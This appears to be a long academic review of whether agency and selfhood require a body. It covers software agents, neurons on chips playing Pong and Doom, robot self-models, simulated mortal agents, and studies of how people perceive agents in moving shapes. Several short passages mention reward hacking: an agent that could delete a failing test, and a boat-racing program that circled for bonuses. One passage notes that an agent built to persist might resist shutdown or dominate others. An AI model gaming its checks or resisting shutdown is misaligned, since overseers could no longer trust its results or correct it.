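In *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, Miller (2025) argues that agency doesn't require a living body. For Miller, an agent intentionally affects an external world, expects a certain result and can compare it with what happens. An embodied thing is a physical thing that can sense the physical world and directly control some objects in it, even if they aren't attached to whatever does the thinking. Agency requires only a sense of embodiment. A brain in a vat that received signals from a simulated world could be an agent, because that world would still be external to the brain.

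Miller's argument depends on feedback. A being that never received information about the effects of its commands couldn't tell one command from another or learn which served its goals. Miller also excludes dreams, arguing that the dreamer's brain creates the whole dream world, so nothing in it can prove the dreamer's expectations wrong. But one person Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues interviewed about sleep reported trying to go deeper into a bodiless state and meeting an unexpected barrier. If the report is accurate, a person's own brain can produce obstacles to what the person is trying to do. Feedback may depend on the result being outside the agent's control, whether or not it comes from outside the agent.

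It is also unclear what a sense of embodiment is. Miller first says that the agent must believe it is embodied, but later treats being able to interact with an external world as sufficient. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can interact with the world of the game, but it is doubtful that it has beliefs about having a body. Since Miller counts AlphaGo as a limited agent, a sense of embodiment must mean only the ability to interact. This is close to the ordinary idea of a feedback loop, so "sense of embodiment" is a rather misleading name for it.

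Miller argues that language models, by contrast, are not agents. Miller imagines a person whose only contact with the world has been sending and receiving telepathic messages. That person could be an agent if they wanted a particular reply and worded their messages to get it. A language model, Miller says, has no such aim and just produces the most likely response. This may be true of a model without a harness, but the booking agent tested whether its rule worked and changed the rule when it didn't. The standard that makes AlphaGo a limited agent also makes the booking agent one, though the booking agent acts in a much larger environment than a Go board.

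### Degrees of agency and learning from results

Miller treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how much an agent can sense, how well it can predict and how much it can control. Chai and Railton similarly rate agency by degree, on seven dimensions. On their scheme, the booking agent rates well above a robot vacuum cleaner for planning and decision-making. Its rating for autonomy is mixed because the user chose the goal but the agent chose the steps.

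Accounts like these fit the evidence about performance well. An agent that can complete most of a set of freelance projects can do more on its own than one that can complete hardly any, and it would be odd if no concept of agency reflected that difference. But these accounts won't convince someone who thinks agency requires one particular ingredient. A car with an excellent engine but no wheels can't drive at all, and similarly, if meaningful agency requires having one's own goals, better planning can't make up for the lack of them.

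Learning might give a software agent goals of its own, if a goal becomes a system's own once success and failure have shaped the system to pursue it. Van Duijn and colleagues include learning in their definition of agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt how they act.

Software agents learn in two ways. During a task, the results of the agent's actions change the text the model receives, which affects what it does next. During training, engineers can have a model attempt many tasks and adjust its weights to make successful behaviour more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. In the booking example, the running copy and its harness used the result of the failed test, but the model's weights did not change. Unless the harness saves a note or the company trains the model on the transcript, the next agent to encounter the same bug may make the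 same mistake.

The division between the weights and the running copy doesn't rule out agency. A person who can no longer form lasting memories can still act using abilities acquired earlier, and the running copy likewise uses what the weights retain from training. But neither one, taken as the self, does everything that might be expected of an agent, because the weights that hold the learning do nothing until someone runs them, and the copy that acts soon ends. Someone who bases agency on learning from results has the strongest case if they treat the whole set-up as the agent, including its saved notes and any later training.

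### From intelligence to agency

The most direct argument that software doesn't need a body is about intelligence. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as having motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and the ability to learn from experience. They argue that none of these requires a presence in physical space. All but prediction require grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they are about. Models can predict text from its statistical patterns alone, but a system can't prefer one state to another unless its symbols refer to something, and it can't discover causes without changing things and seeing what follows. Ma and Narayanan think a digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this.

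Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that lives on a server, browses the internet and writes its own tools. A cooperative human sets it the goal of earning a certain amount of money. It might sell code repairs and data processing, compare the earnings from each and expand the more profitable service. The human transfers money and passes identity checks for it, but contributes no ideas. Ma and Narayanan also answer the view that intelligence is rooted in survival. They say that staying alive is just a long and difficult goal in a complicated environment, and that a digital environment could in principle offer goals of similar difficulty.

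The growing success of agents at paid work makes this conclusion about intelligence more plausible. It doesn't establish agency, because Ma and Narayanan define an agent from the start as anything that senses and acts in a continuous loop. The booking agent meets that definition, but their argument gives readers who reject the definition no reason to change their minds.

An intelligent system has goal-directed agency only if a goal guides what it does. The booking agent's response to the failed test is reasonable evidence that a goal guides its actions. Meaningful agency also requires that the goal be the system's own and that failure matter to it. Ma and Narayanan don't try to show either. They let a human set the goals, and they regard feelings and the ability to create new goals autonomously as features of human intelligence that other intelligence can lack.

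### What feedback from files can and can't replace

A body exposes an agent's mistakes regardless of what the agent believes. Someone who misjudges a step, for example, stumbles. Files and programs can also expose mistakes. The model's first rule for leap years looked sensible but failed the test. A body therefore seems to have no special advantage over a well-tested program for correcting mistakes.

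But an agent with access to the tests could also make them pass by deleting the one about 2100. Miller describes a similar, earlier case in which OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of racing, because the bonuses raised its score. Ma and Narayanan say that rewards must be grounded in real-world usefulness, and both examples show why. The score was real feedback about the game, but the program could raise it without doing what the designers wanted.

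Signals can also mislead a bacterium, as when *E. coli* swims toward the aspartate variant that it can't use. But its living body needs food, so the cell starves if it follows such signals for too long, which limits how far its signals can depart from its needs. If the booking agent deletes the test, the program will accept bookings for 29 February 2100, a date that won't exist. The program's users may have to deal with the error one day, but the agent loses nothing.

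Ma and Narayanan assume that computing power and energy cost their imaginary agent practically nothing. One could try to give a software agent something to lose by making it pay for its server out of its earnings, with the server shutting down when the money runs out. Failure would then end something, so it would matter in the thin sense.

Whether failure would end the self depends on which thing the self is. The weights would remain on a disk without having to do anything to preserve themselves, and could be run again years later. The character might carry on in thousands of other copies. The running copy would stop, but it also stops when it succeeds, as the booking agent did once the tests had passed. Only the whole set-up, including its customers, money, saved notes and tools, would last longer if it succeeded and fall apart if it failed.

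In this respect the self-funding agent would resemble a company more than a bacterium, and enactivists would probably disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about companies. Even those who allow agents without a metabolism might object that a file of notes, unlike a human habit, lasts without being used. A company also has staff who may be humiliated or frightened when it does badly, whereas, as far as anyone knows, nothing in the self-funding agent would mind if it failed.

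## Neurons in a dish and robots that are given a body

Researchers have tried to supply some of what software agents lack by connecting living brain cells to simulated games, building robots that learn where their own bodies end, and writing programs that can die. Each project supplies a different thing that a body might provide: feedback, a boundary between the system and the world, or something to lose.

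### How a culture of neurons came to play Pong

In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew brain cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered in electrodes. They connected the chip to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball, and called the system DishBrain.

Eight electrodes delivered the position of the ball. The ball's height determined which electrode sent the pulses, and their rate rose from 4 to 40 a second as the ball got closer. Software read the cells' activity in other, fixed regions of the chip. Activity in some of these regions moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. The cells had settled on the chip at random, so their arrangement didn't favour good play.

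When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same burst for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received unpredictable pulses for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues chose these signals, neither of which is obviously a reward, to test the free energy principle, which holds that self-organising systems act to make their sensory input more predictable. If the theory is right, a culture should come to hit the ball because missing it produces unpredictable input.

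The experiment compared the cultures with three controls: chips that held only nutrient fluid, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball, and a paddle driven by computer-generated noise. The analysis covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes and compared the first five minutes with the remaining fifteen. The average rally, or number of hits before a miss, grew significantly only for cultures that received the signals. Human cells started worse than the controls and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cells.

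The statistics (t = 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells) make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how well the cultures played. The cultures didn't play very well, and Kagan and colleagues counted anything over three hits in a row as a long rally. The cultures also seemed to start learning again in each new session.

A second experiment tested whether the feedback mattered. One group of cultures received the usual signals after hits and misses. A second group received silence instead of these signals before the ball restarted. For a third group, the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. All three groups received the ball's position, but only the first improved significantly over a session. The second group also did better than the third, but by a smaller margin than the first did. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for the cultures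 to improve, and a miss also had to change what the cells received.

The explanation is less well supported than the result. Silence left the cells' activity more disordered than random pulses did, yet the cultures learned less from it, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that they avoid disorder. Kagan and colleagues call their evidence for the theory supportive but not conclusive. They also mention a more mechanical possibility, that regular bursts stabilise whichever connections were active around a hit and random pulses disrupt those active around a miss.

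*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes earlier experiments in which cultures steered simulated animals and learned to keep a simulated aircraft level. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* recounts how a lamprey's brainstem, connected to a mobile robot, compensated when experimenters altered the sensors on one side. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, cites an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer containing no cells, also improved at Pong. Few people would call the gel an agent, so improving at Pong doesn't by itself make the neurons agents.

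### The dispute over "sentient" and "embodied"

Kagan and colleagues called the cultures sentient in the sense of being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty scientists objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They defended the widespread negative reaction among researchers and challenged the central claim that a layer of neurons had shown "intelligent and sentient behavior".

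Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense, much as work on the free energy principle uses "surprise" and "belief" as names for mathematical quantities. They proposed that future papers include glossaries, and accepted that they had left out some earlier research.

This definition is too broad to support the ordinary meaning of the word, since even a robot vacuum cleaner that learns would meet it. The Ethics Blog, run by philosophers at Uppsala University, pointed out that the word caused a stir because readers took it in its everyday sense, while the team meant something only specialists would recognise. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the results were interesting but simple circuit responses. By contrast, *Playing Brains* (Milford,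 Shaw and Starke, 2023) took the team's theory seriously and argued that, on the theory's own assumptions, the design might risk creating artificial suffering.

Kagan and colleagues also used "embodied" in a technical sense, which required a separation between internal and external states, and feedback about the effects of actions. The culture had a sensorimotor body only in this thin sense. It had no counterpart to the sense of where one's limbs are, which the team found infeasible to add. The feedback was real, but treating it as a game of Pong was partly the experimenters' interpretation, since the same pulses could have represented the angle of a pole or the position of a car instead of a paddle.

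The paper calls the behaviour "externally defined", which is a large concession on the question of meaningful agency. Things can go badly for the cells, because they will die without nutrients, but technicians feed them whether or not the paddle hits the ball. The culture has a living body and a kind of sensorimotor body, and what happens to one hardly affects the other.

### Coached organoids and a game of Doom

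More recent experiments have given neurons harder tasks. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports on organoids, pieces of brain tissue smaller than a peppercorn, grown from mouse stem cells. The task was to keep a virtual pole upright by pushing the cart it stood on. Electrical signals conveyed the pole's angle to the organoid, and the organoid's activity determined the push.

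The organoid received no training signal while it was balancing the pole. After the pole fell, the software compared the average time over the last five attempts with the average over the last twenty. If the organoid was not improving, the software stimulated some of its neurons. In one condition the software picked them at random, and in another a reinforcement-learning algorithm picked them based on which stimulations had helped before.

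Robbins and colleagues counted a 15-minute training period as successful if it beat a threshold based on the best 1% of results from a random controller. Organoids with the adaptive coach succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 4.5% with random stimulation. In their 2024 preprint, the figures were 22.8% and 4.4%, so the advantage of coaching looks reliable, but its size is less certain. After 45 minutes of rest, performance returned to its starting level.

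Some of the learning took place in the coaching algorithm, which kept track of what worked, but the tissue also had to change in response, and it did. Keith Hengen, a biologist who took no part in the study, said that the organoid has "no body to sustain, no goals to pursue". Hengen was praising the tissue for adapting without these, but their absence also makes the result weak evidence of agency. The experimenters set the goal of balancing the pole, and the algorithm stimulated the tissue to achieve it.

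How much the neurons contributed is even less clear in a 2026 demonstration by Cortical Labs, where Brett Kagan is chief scientific officer. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, 200,000 human neurons, paired with a standard learning algorithm, played the shooting game Doom clumsily, but better than the algorithm alone. But Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, found a warning in the notes that the programmer, Sean Cole, published with the code. The software that translates the cells' activity into moves tends to start determining the moves itself. Cole included settings for testing whether the cells matter, but without a clear result from such tests, it is hard to say what they contributed. Kagan warned against saying that the cells like playing, and compared this to asking whether a computer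 likes its reward function.

### Robots that learn which body is theirs

The neurons in these experiments received feedback from their activity, but nobody tried to get them to distinguish their own body from the rest of the world. Some roboticists consider that ability the beginning of a self. In *The “me” in the machine*, Prescott contrasts Descartes, who thought the self was irreducible, with Hume, who found only a flow of experience and no constant self behind it. If the self is made up of several processes, engineers can try to build them one at a time, which would be hard to do with an irreducible self.

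Suppose a humanoid robot has cameras, touch sensors and an arm, but is not told which of the things it sees is its arm. It sends random commands to its motors and records what its sensors detect, a method called motor babbling. It uses these records to learn to predict the effects of each command. One hand in view moves as the robot predicts. A visitor's hand moves at other times, and a cup on the table stays still, so the robot classifies only the first hand as its own.

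Movement alone can mislead a robot about what belongs to its body, because a remote-controlled toy would also obey its commands. Touch gives another clue. When the robot touches its own arm, sensors in both the fingers and the arm register contact, but when it touches the toy, only the sensors in the fingers do. Liesner and Kunde give touch a similar role in people's sense that a body is theirs.

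Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, in *Understanding the sense of self through robotics*, describe an emerging view that robots can generate key phenomena of the self, including the feeling of owning a body, if they have suitable sensors and motors and several layers of predictive models. The procedure above gives a robot a working boundary between itself and its surroundings, but accurate predictions don't establish whether the robot feels anything about the arm it has classified as its own.

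In the essay *The synthetic self*, the roboticist Prescott argues that human experience emerges from the distinction between what is and isn't part of the embodied "me". If so, a disembodied AI could never have a sense of self similar to ours, but a robot might, even if its body were quite unlike ours.

The conclusion rules out only a self like ours, so it leaves room for the stranger candidates that philosophers have proposed for language models, such as a conversation thread. The distinction between self and world may not need a physical body either. A software agent that shares a folder with several people could learn which changes result from its own commands. That would give it a boundary of sorts between its own actions and other people's. People who feel bodiless in a dream don't experience the distinction between body and world, but Prescott could reply that they learned it while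 awake.

### From vulnerability to care

A robot can have an accurate model of where its arm ends but no stake in whether someone removes it. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose building such a stake into artificial agents. They present a theoretical framework and cite other researchers' simulations as support.

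They define an embodied agent as one whose sensors, effectors and rules for choosing actions are part of the environment, so events there can change them. Such an agent is vulnerable to the extent that these changes make it more likely to reach a terminal state, where its actions make no difference. It is mortal if such states exist and nobody resets it after it reaches one. A video game character that reappears at the start of the level is therefore not mortal in this sense.

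Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent of this kind has reason to keep its options open, because having many ways to influence the future makes it less likely to get stuck in a fatal situation. They call this influence empowerment. Other agents can widen or narrow an agent's options, so protecting their options often benefits it over long periods. They add that the boundary of the self depends partly on what an agent can reliably predict and coordinate with. A dependable partner may therefore come to count as part of the self, and the agent will look after that partner as it does its own body.

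The simulations they cite do not adequately support this last step. In one, agents had to keep their own internal state within limits to survive. Agents that could observe a partner's condition helped only when the experimenters made that condition part of the agent's own drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues see this as evidence that care comes from extending the self, but the experimenters did the extending, and being vulnerable was not enough to make the agents care. An agent could also preserve its options by dominating others, which Christov-Moore and colleagues consider shortsighted in many settings but not in all. They acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down.

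### An agent that can die

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked when an artificial system's use of language becomes part of a life of its own, and they experimented on a program they had built with a drive to persist. They set three requirements: a continuing body that affects what the system does and bears the consequences; exchanges in which each side changes the other's behaviour; and precariousness, meaning that the system's own conduct affects whether it can continue. By this standard, an ordinary task robot has a body but isn't precarious. They think six earlier systems meet all three requirements, including a simulation in which language-model agents lose power every turn and shut down permanently when it reaches zero.

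The body of their "embodied mortal agent" is a single number, its health, which starts at 350 and never rises. Each damaging event changes it as follows, apart from some random variation:

new health = h − b × (2 − h/350)

Here h is the agent's current health and b is the basic damage. An event that removes 1 point at full health removes nearly 2 when the agent is close to death. The agent dies when its health reaches zero.

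In each encounter, a scripted partner makes a request, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can refuse silently, losing nothing; refuse and appeal for protection, with a basic loss of 0.25 points; or answer, with a loss of 1.75 points, while either appealing for protection or offering the answer in exchange for it. Ageing also does four points of basic damage per encounter, unless the partner protects the agent. At full health, the agent therefore loses about 4 points by staying silent, 1.75 by giving an answer that wins protection, and 5.75 by giving one that doesn't. Answering is better than silence if the chance of protection is above roughly 44%.

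The agent estimates this chance from its past encounters, giving more weight to similarly worded requests and to experience with the same partner. It then tends to choose the action that gives the longest expected remaining life. The program turns each choice into fixed text, so "learning language" here means learning which kind of plea works after which kind of request.

Some agents met partners who mostly rewarded appeals if the request had been polite, and offers of exchange if it had been businesslike. Others met partners with the opposite habits. After up to 60 encounters, the two groups had learned opposite ways of responding. Agents that used this detailed knowledge survived longer than versions that ignored the wording and the partner. The gain was about 1.4 encounters in one population of 200 and 1.6 in another, or between 5% and 6%.

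To test what mortality contributed, Chen and Chen continued each life in three versions. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, the program restored the agent's health after every round. In the third, health never changed. Agents in all three versions kept using what they had learned, and the right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in each. A good answer left the agent healthier in the next round only in the mortal version.

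That last result was inevitable, since restoring an agent's health removes any difference in it. The agents in the other two versions also maximised an outside score that ignored health, so it was predictable that only the mortal agents took their health into account. The more informative finding is that agents still communicated effectively when their survival was not at stake. Mortality changed the purpose of communication, but agents could use it just as well to earn points.

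### Whether a simulated body would do as well

A simulated body can supply feedback, as DishBrain's paddle did. It can probably supply a boundary too, because motor babbling needs only commands and sensor readings, and a simulated robot has both. A physical robot's advantage is that it encounters things nobody programmed, such as a loose cable or sunlight in a camera. Christov-Moore and colleagues note that simulated agents usually have parts that nothing in the simulation can alter, whereas the physical world can alter any part of an organism. But this difference is one of degree, and they suggest simulations in which sensors wear out and motors weaken.

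McKeown argues that a being's bodily form shapes its options and values. If so, the kind of body matters, whether or not it is physical. Bodily form clearly affects options, as in Christov-Moore and colleagues' example of opposable thumbs, which let humans handle many kinds of tools. Its effect on values is less straightforward. Chen and Chen's agent has only one need, so its body gives it reason to want only protection, while an animal that can be cold, hungry and injured must weigh its needs against each other. Yet people with very similar bodies disagree deeply about what matters, so bodily form can narrow a being's values without determining them.

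Real stakes are the hardest thing to simulate. Chen and Chen saved a snapshot of each agent and ran several futures from it, so when one version died, the others and the snapshot were unaffected. They say their agent is mortal only in its function within the simulation, and they hope to try a physical body in which some damage is irreversible. A physical body wouldn't be enough to make the stakes real if engineers could load the same software into a new one. The stakes would be real for a program with a simulated body if its failure erased the only copy.

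The neurons in DishBrain can't be copied in this way, and they do die, but their survival doesn't depend on how they play. Experimenters could change that by supplying nutrients only when the paddle hit the ball. The culture would then have to act to survive, somewhat as a bacterium has to find food. Stapleton and Froese might still object that the experimenters had imposed this dependence from outside, but it would be harder to say that nothing was at stake for the cells, or to dismiss the worry about artificial suffering.

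## Moving triangles and what makes people see an agent

People watching the paddle hit the ball in DishBrain can easily say that something is playing, whatever was at stake for the neurons. Psychologists have studied judgements like this using much simpler things, such as shapes moving on a screen. A drawn triangle has no living body, no felt body and no sensors or motors. If people still see it as an agent, something other than a body must be prompting them.

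### A film of two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by photographing cardboard shapes on a lit glass plate, moving them slightly between shots.

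The large triangle comes out of the rectangle and hits the small one until it stands still against the wall. Meanwhile the disc goes inside. The large triangle follows and chases it from corner to corner until the small triangle opens the door. The disc gets out, and the two shut the large triangle in. It escapes, chases them twice around the rectangle, loses them and breaks down the walls. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own summary because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow.

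They told the first group, 34 women, only to "write down what happened in the picture". One woman described it almost entirely in terms of shapes, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story.

The second group, 36 women, was told to treat the movements as the actions of persons. Their answers therefore can't show that people see agents without prompting, but they show how much viewers agreed. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and 33 thought the disc went into the house because it was frightened or wanted protection. Half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman, though nothing in the film indicates the sex of any shape.

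A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, though their stories had much less in common. One was about a man struggling with Woman, Evil and Fate, and another was about a prisoner escaping his executioner. Reversing the film also changed which shape seemed to hit the other, because viewers tend to see whichever shape moves first as the cause.

### Later viewers, human and artificial

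Many later researchers reused the 1944 film, which left open whether the result depended on that particular story. For *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, Ratajska and colleagues made 32 new colour videos with various plots and showed them to 66 people. According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, their work showed that shapes of many kinds can convey rich stories, including ones without conflict, in 13 to 23 seconds.

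In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) tested whether people see the right intentions. To get movements with known intentions, they had pairs of adults in Berlin steer two arrowheads around a screen while chasing, courting, following, guarding, fighting or playing. Each pair earned money whenever a third person, watching only the arrowheads, could tell which of the six they were doing. Barrett and colleagues kept the 24 clearest of 240 recordings. Twelve other German adults watched these and chose the right intention 75% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

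An easier version used 20-second clips and offered two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Forty German adults scored 80%. Twenty-three Shuar adults, from a hunting and gardening people in the Ecuadorian Amazon, scored 79%, although they had hardly ever used a computer and many were surprised to see dots moving on the screen. Using clear clips probably raised both scores but doesn't explain why they were so similar. German four- and five-year-olds also scored above chance, while three-year-olds did not.

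Chasing and fighting may be easier to recognise across cultures than subtler exchanges. In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) asked 48 Japanese and 49 British adults to move two triangles on a touchscreen so that they seemed to be, for example, teasing or surprising each other. About half of each national group were autistic. Months later, the participants rated from 0 to 100 how well each of six words fitted animations that others had made. Their score was their rating for the right word minus their average rating for the wrong ones.

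Non-autistic British viewers scored about 9 points lower on animations by autistic people than on those by non-autistic people. This difference did not appear in Japan. British viewers also did slightly better when the movements resembled their own, but Japanese viewers did not. Earlier studies had found that autistic people attribute less intention to animated triangles, and researchers often took this as a deficit. But non-autistic experimenters had made those animations, so some of the difference may come from a mismatch between animator and viewer.

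Even neurotypical people disagree over which clips look social, according to The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels*. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features affect social perception differently from person to person, but consistently within each person.

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI models that can interpret images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 12 short triangle clips. Other language models scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5. On clips in which one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other, the nine models averaged 2.31, compared with published averages of 4.3 for non-autistic adults and 2.9 for autistic adults. On clips in which one triangle only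 follows or chases the other, the models' scores were close to those of non-autistic adults.

The comparison is uneven because human raters scored the people, and the models saw each clip as a grid of 16 still frames instead of a moving film. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the frames for four of the models, the average hardly changed. Heider and Simmel's viewers told quite different stories when the film ran backwards, so these models were probably responding more to the arrangement of the shapes than to the order of events.

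### Three cues that something is an agent

Heider and Simmel's analysis of their film includes two of the cues that later research has examined. One is self-started motion. Whenever a triangle and the door moved together, viewers said the triangle was pushing or pulling the door. The two are in contact and move at the same time, so their shared motion doesn't show which is moving the other. But the triangle also moves when nothing is touching it, and the door never does. Heider and Simmel predicted that if the door had moved by itself elsewhere in the film and the triangle hadn't, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle.

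This cue resembles Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of interactional asymmetry, but a thing can look like the source of its own activity when it isn't. The cardboard triangle seemed to start moving by itself because the film didn't show the hand that moved it.

The second cue is reaction at a distance. If a red circle rolls into a green one and the green one moves off, people see a collision. But if the green one moves away just before the red one reaches it, the circles look alive, according to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*. The red one seems to want to catch the green one, and the green one seems to want to escape. The details of the movement then suggest what kind of encounter it is. In Barrett and colleagues' recordings, the chasing arrowhead averaged 740 pixels a second and the following one 137.

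Infants also use an object's reactions to judge whether it is an agent. Earlier work suggested that they treat an object as an agent if it responds to their own actions, whatever form the response takes. Beier and Carey (2013) found that context matters when infants watch the object respond to someone else, and concluded that the two situations involve different mechanisms.

The third cue is efficient pursuit of a goal, and the best evidence for it comes from infants.

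### The jumping circle

Infants look less at something as they get used to it and look longer when something unexpected happens. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) relied on this in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. They repeatedly showed infants a small circle that approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the rectangle. In one test the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

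The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path, which was new to them. If they had learned only how the circle moves, they should have looked longer at the straight path. Their response makes sense if they had understood the jump as a way of reaching the large circle, because jumping is pointless when nothing is in the way. A comparison group had seen the same jump with the rectangle off to one side, blocking nothing. These infants showed no such difference, so a general dislike of needless jumping can't explain the result.

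The small circle in this experiment also moved by itself, which might have made it look like an agent. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues therefore ran three further experiments to test whether self-started motion was necessary (*Goal attribution without agency cues*, 1999). *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports that infants still expected the efficient path when the experimenters had removed all such cues. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (Csibra, 2008), even younger infants attributed goals to an object that didn't look like an agent. The most important cue was that its behaviour varied, for example by reaching the same place by different routes.

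Infants may see a goal here without seeing a mind. Csibra and Gergely illustrate this with two explanations of why a chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the road and where the chicken ends up, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken. They suggest that one-year-olds give explanations of the first kind, and later learn to add beliefs and desires because some behaviour makes no sense without them. For example, looking for keys in an empty drawer makes sense only if the person falsely believes the keys might be there.

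Csibra and Gergely admit that their experiments can't rule out that infants also attribute desires. Looking times are an indirect measure, because researchers have to infer from them what the infant found odd. But the studies make it hard to argue that people must recognise a body, or even a living thing, before they can see a goal.

### What the viewer contributes

The same object can look more like an agent to one person than to another. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three causes of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to other things. People know human minds best, so they use that knowledge to understand something unfamiliar, particularly if it looks or moves like a person. They also want to predict and control their surroundings, and imagining a motive behind a machine's erratic behaviour can seem to help. Finally,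 people who lack company may look for it in pets, gadgets or gods.

Collins, Murad and Manji (2025), in *Sound effects have only minor contribution to perceptions of anthropomorphism and animacy*, list loneliness, age, personality and culture among the known influences on anthropomorphism. They also cite research suggesting that people anthropomorphise an object more the longer they interact with it. Adding sound effects to animated shapes made little difference to how human or alive they seemed.

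None of these causes depends on whether the thing really is an agent. A lonely person's robot vacuum cleaner works like anyone else's. If two people disagree about whether it is an agent because one of them is lonely, one of them may be mistaken, and they needn't have chosen different reference frames in Abel and colleagues' sense.

### Agency and experience

Seeing a mind in something involves more than seeing a goal. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner analysed 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters. These included a baby, a five-year-old girl, adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and the robot Kismet, which has an expressive face. Each survey showed the characters in pairs and asked which was more capable of one thing, such as feeling pain or making plans.

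Gray, Gray and Wegner found that 18 mental capacities fell into two groups. They called one "experience", which included 11 capacities such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. The other, "agency", contained seven: self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. A character's position on these two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in the ratings, and experience accounted for most of that variation.

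Respondents rated the baby high on experience and low on agency, and God the reverse. They gave the robot very low ratings for experience and modest ones for agency, and rated adults high on both. They thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for wrongdoing, and they were more reluctant to harm characters with more experience.

Agency in this survey requires much more than the capacity to act toward goals. A sponge larva swimming to a reef would presumably score close to zero on it. Desire fell under experience, although List and Pettit include desire-like states in their definition of an agent. So the survey doesn't show that people see no goals in babies or frogs.

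The division may also reflect the choice of characters. Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman argued in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017) that two dimensions describe how people compare very different beings, but not how they divide up mental life itself. When the researchers asked more directly how people divide it up, they found three groups of capacities, which they labelled body, heart and mind. Hunger and pain were in the body group, separate from emotions such as pride.

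Respondents to an English-language online survey may not be typical either. In *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness*, Neldner and colleagues (2026) asked 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults whether animals have thoughts and feelings. Views on whether animals' feelings are like human ones varied with culture.

### Whether observers look for a body

God's high rating for agency suggests that observers will attribute planning and self-control to something without a body. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found something similar for companies in *Intuitions about consciousness* (2008). The people they surveyed thought it sounded natural to say that a company intended to release a product or wanted to change its image, but odd to say that it was feeling upset or experiencing great joy. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people use different cues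 for feelings than for beliefs and intentions, and that a company lacks the kind of physical make-up that suggests feelings.

Critics pointed out that some of the sentences differed in other ways. For instance, a sentence that sounded natural might also mention what the company was upset about. Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols (2013) raised a more basic problem. People who say a company wants something may be talking about its staff. If so, Knobe and Prinz's participants were attributing minds to many people with bodies, rather than to something without a body. Asking people which sentences sound natural therefore won't settle whether companies act or only their members do.

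A visible body can even make someone seem less of an agent. In *More Than a Body* (2011), Kurt Gray, Knobe and colleagues reported six experiments in which they drew attention to people's bodies, for example by showing a photograph with bare skin instead of just the face. Participants then saw the person as less capable of self-control and planning, but more capable of pain, pleasure and other feelings. In one experiment they were also less willing to give electric shocks to a man shown without a shirt.

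These results fit the survey's two dimensions. They also count against the common view that seeing someone as a body means seeing them as a mere object, since participants would then have attributed less of both kinds of mental capacity to that person. The experiments tested the effect of attending to a body, but participants knew that everyone in the photographs had one, so the results don't show whether people could see an agent without a body.

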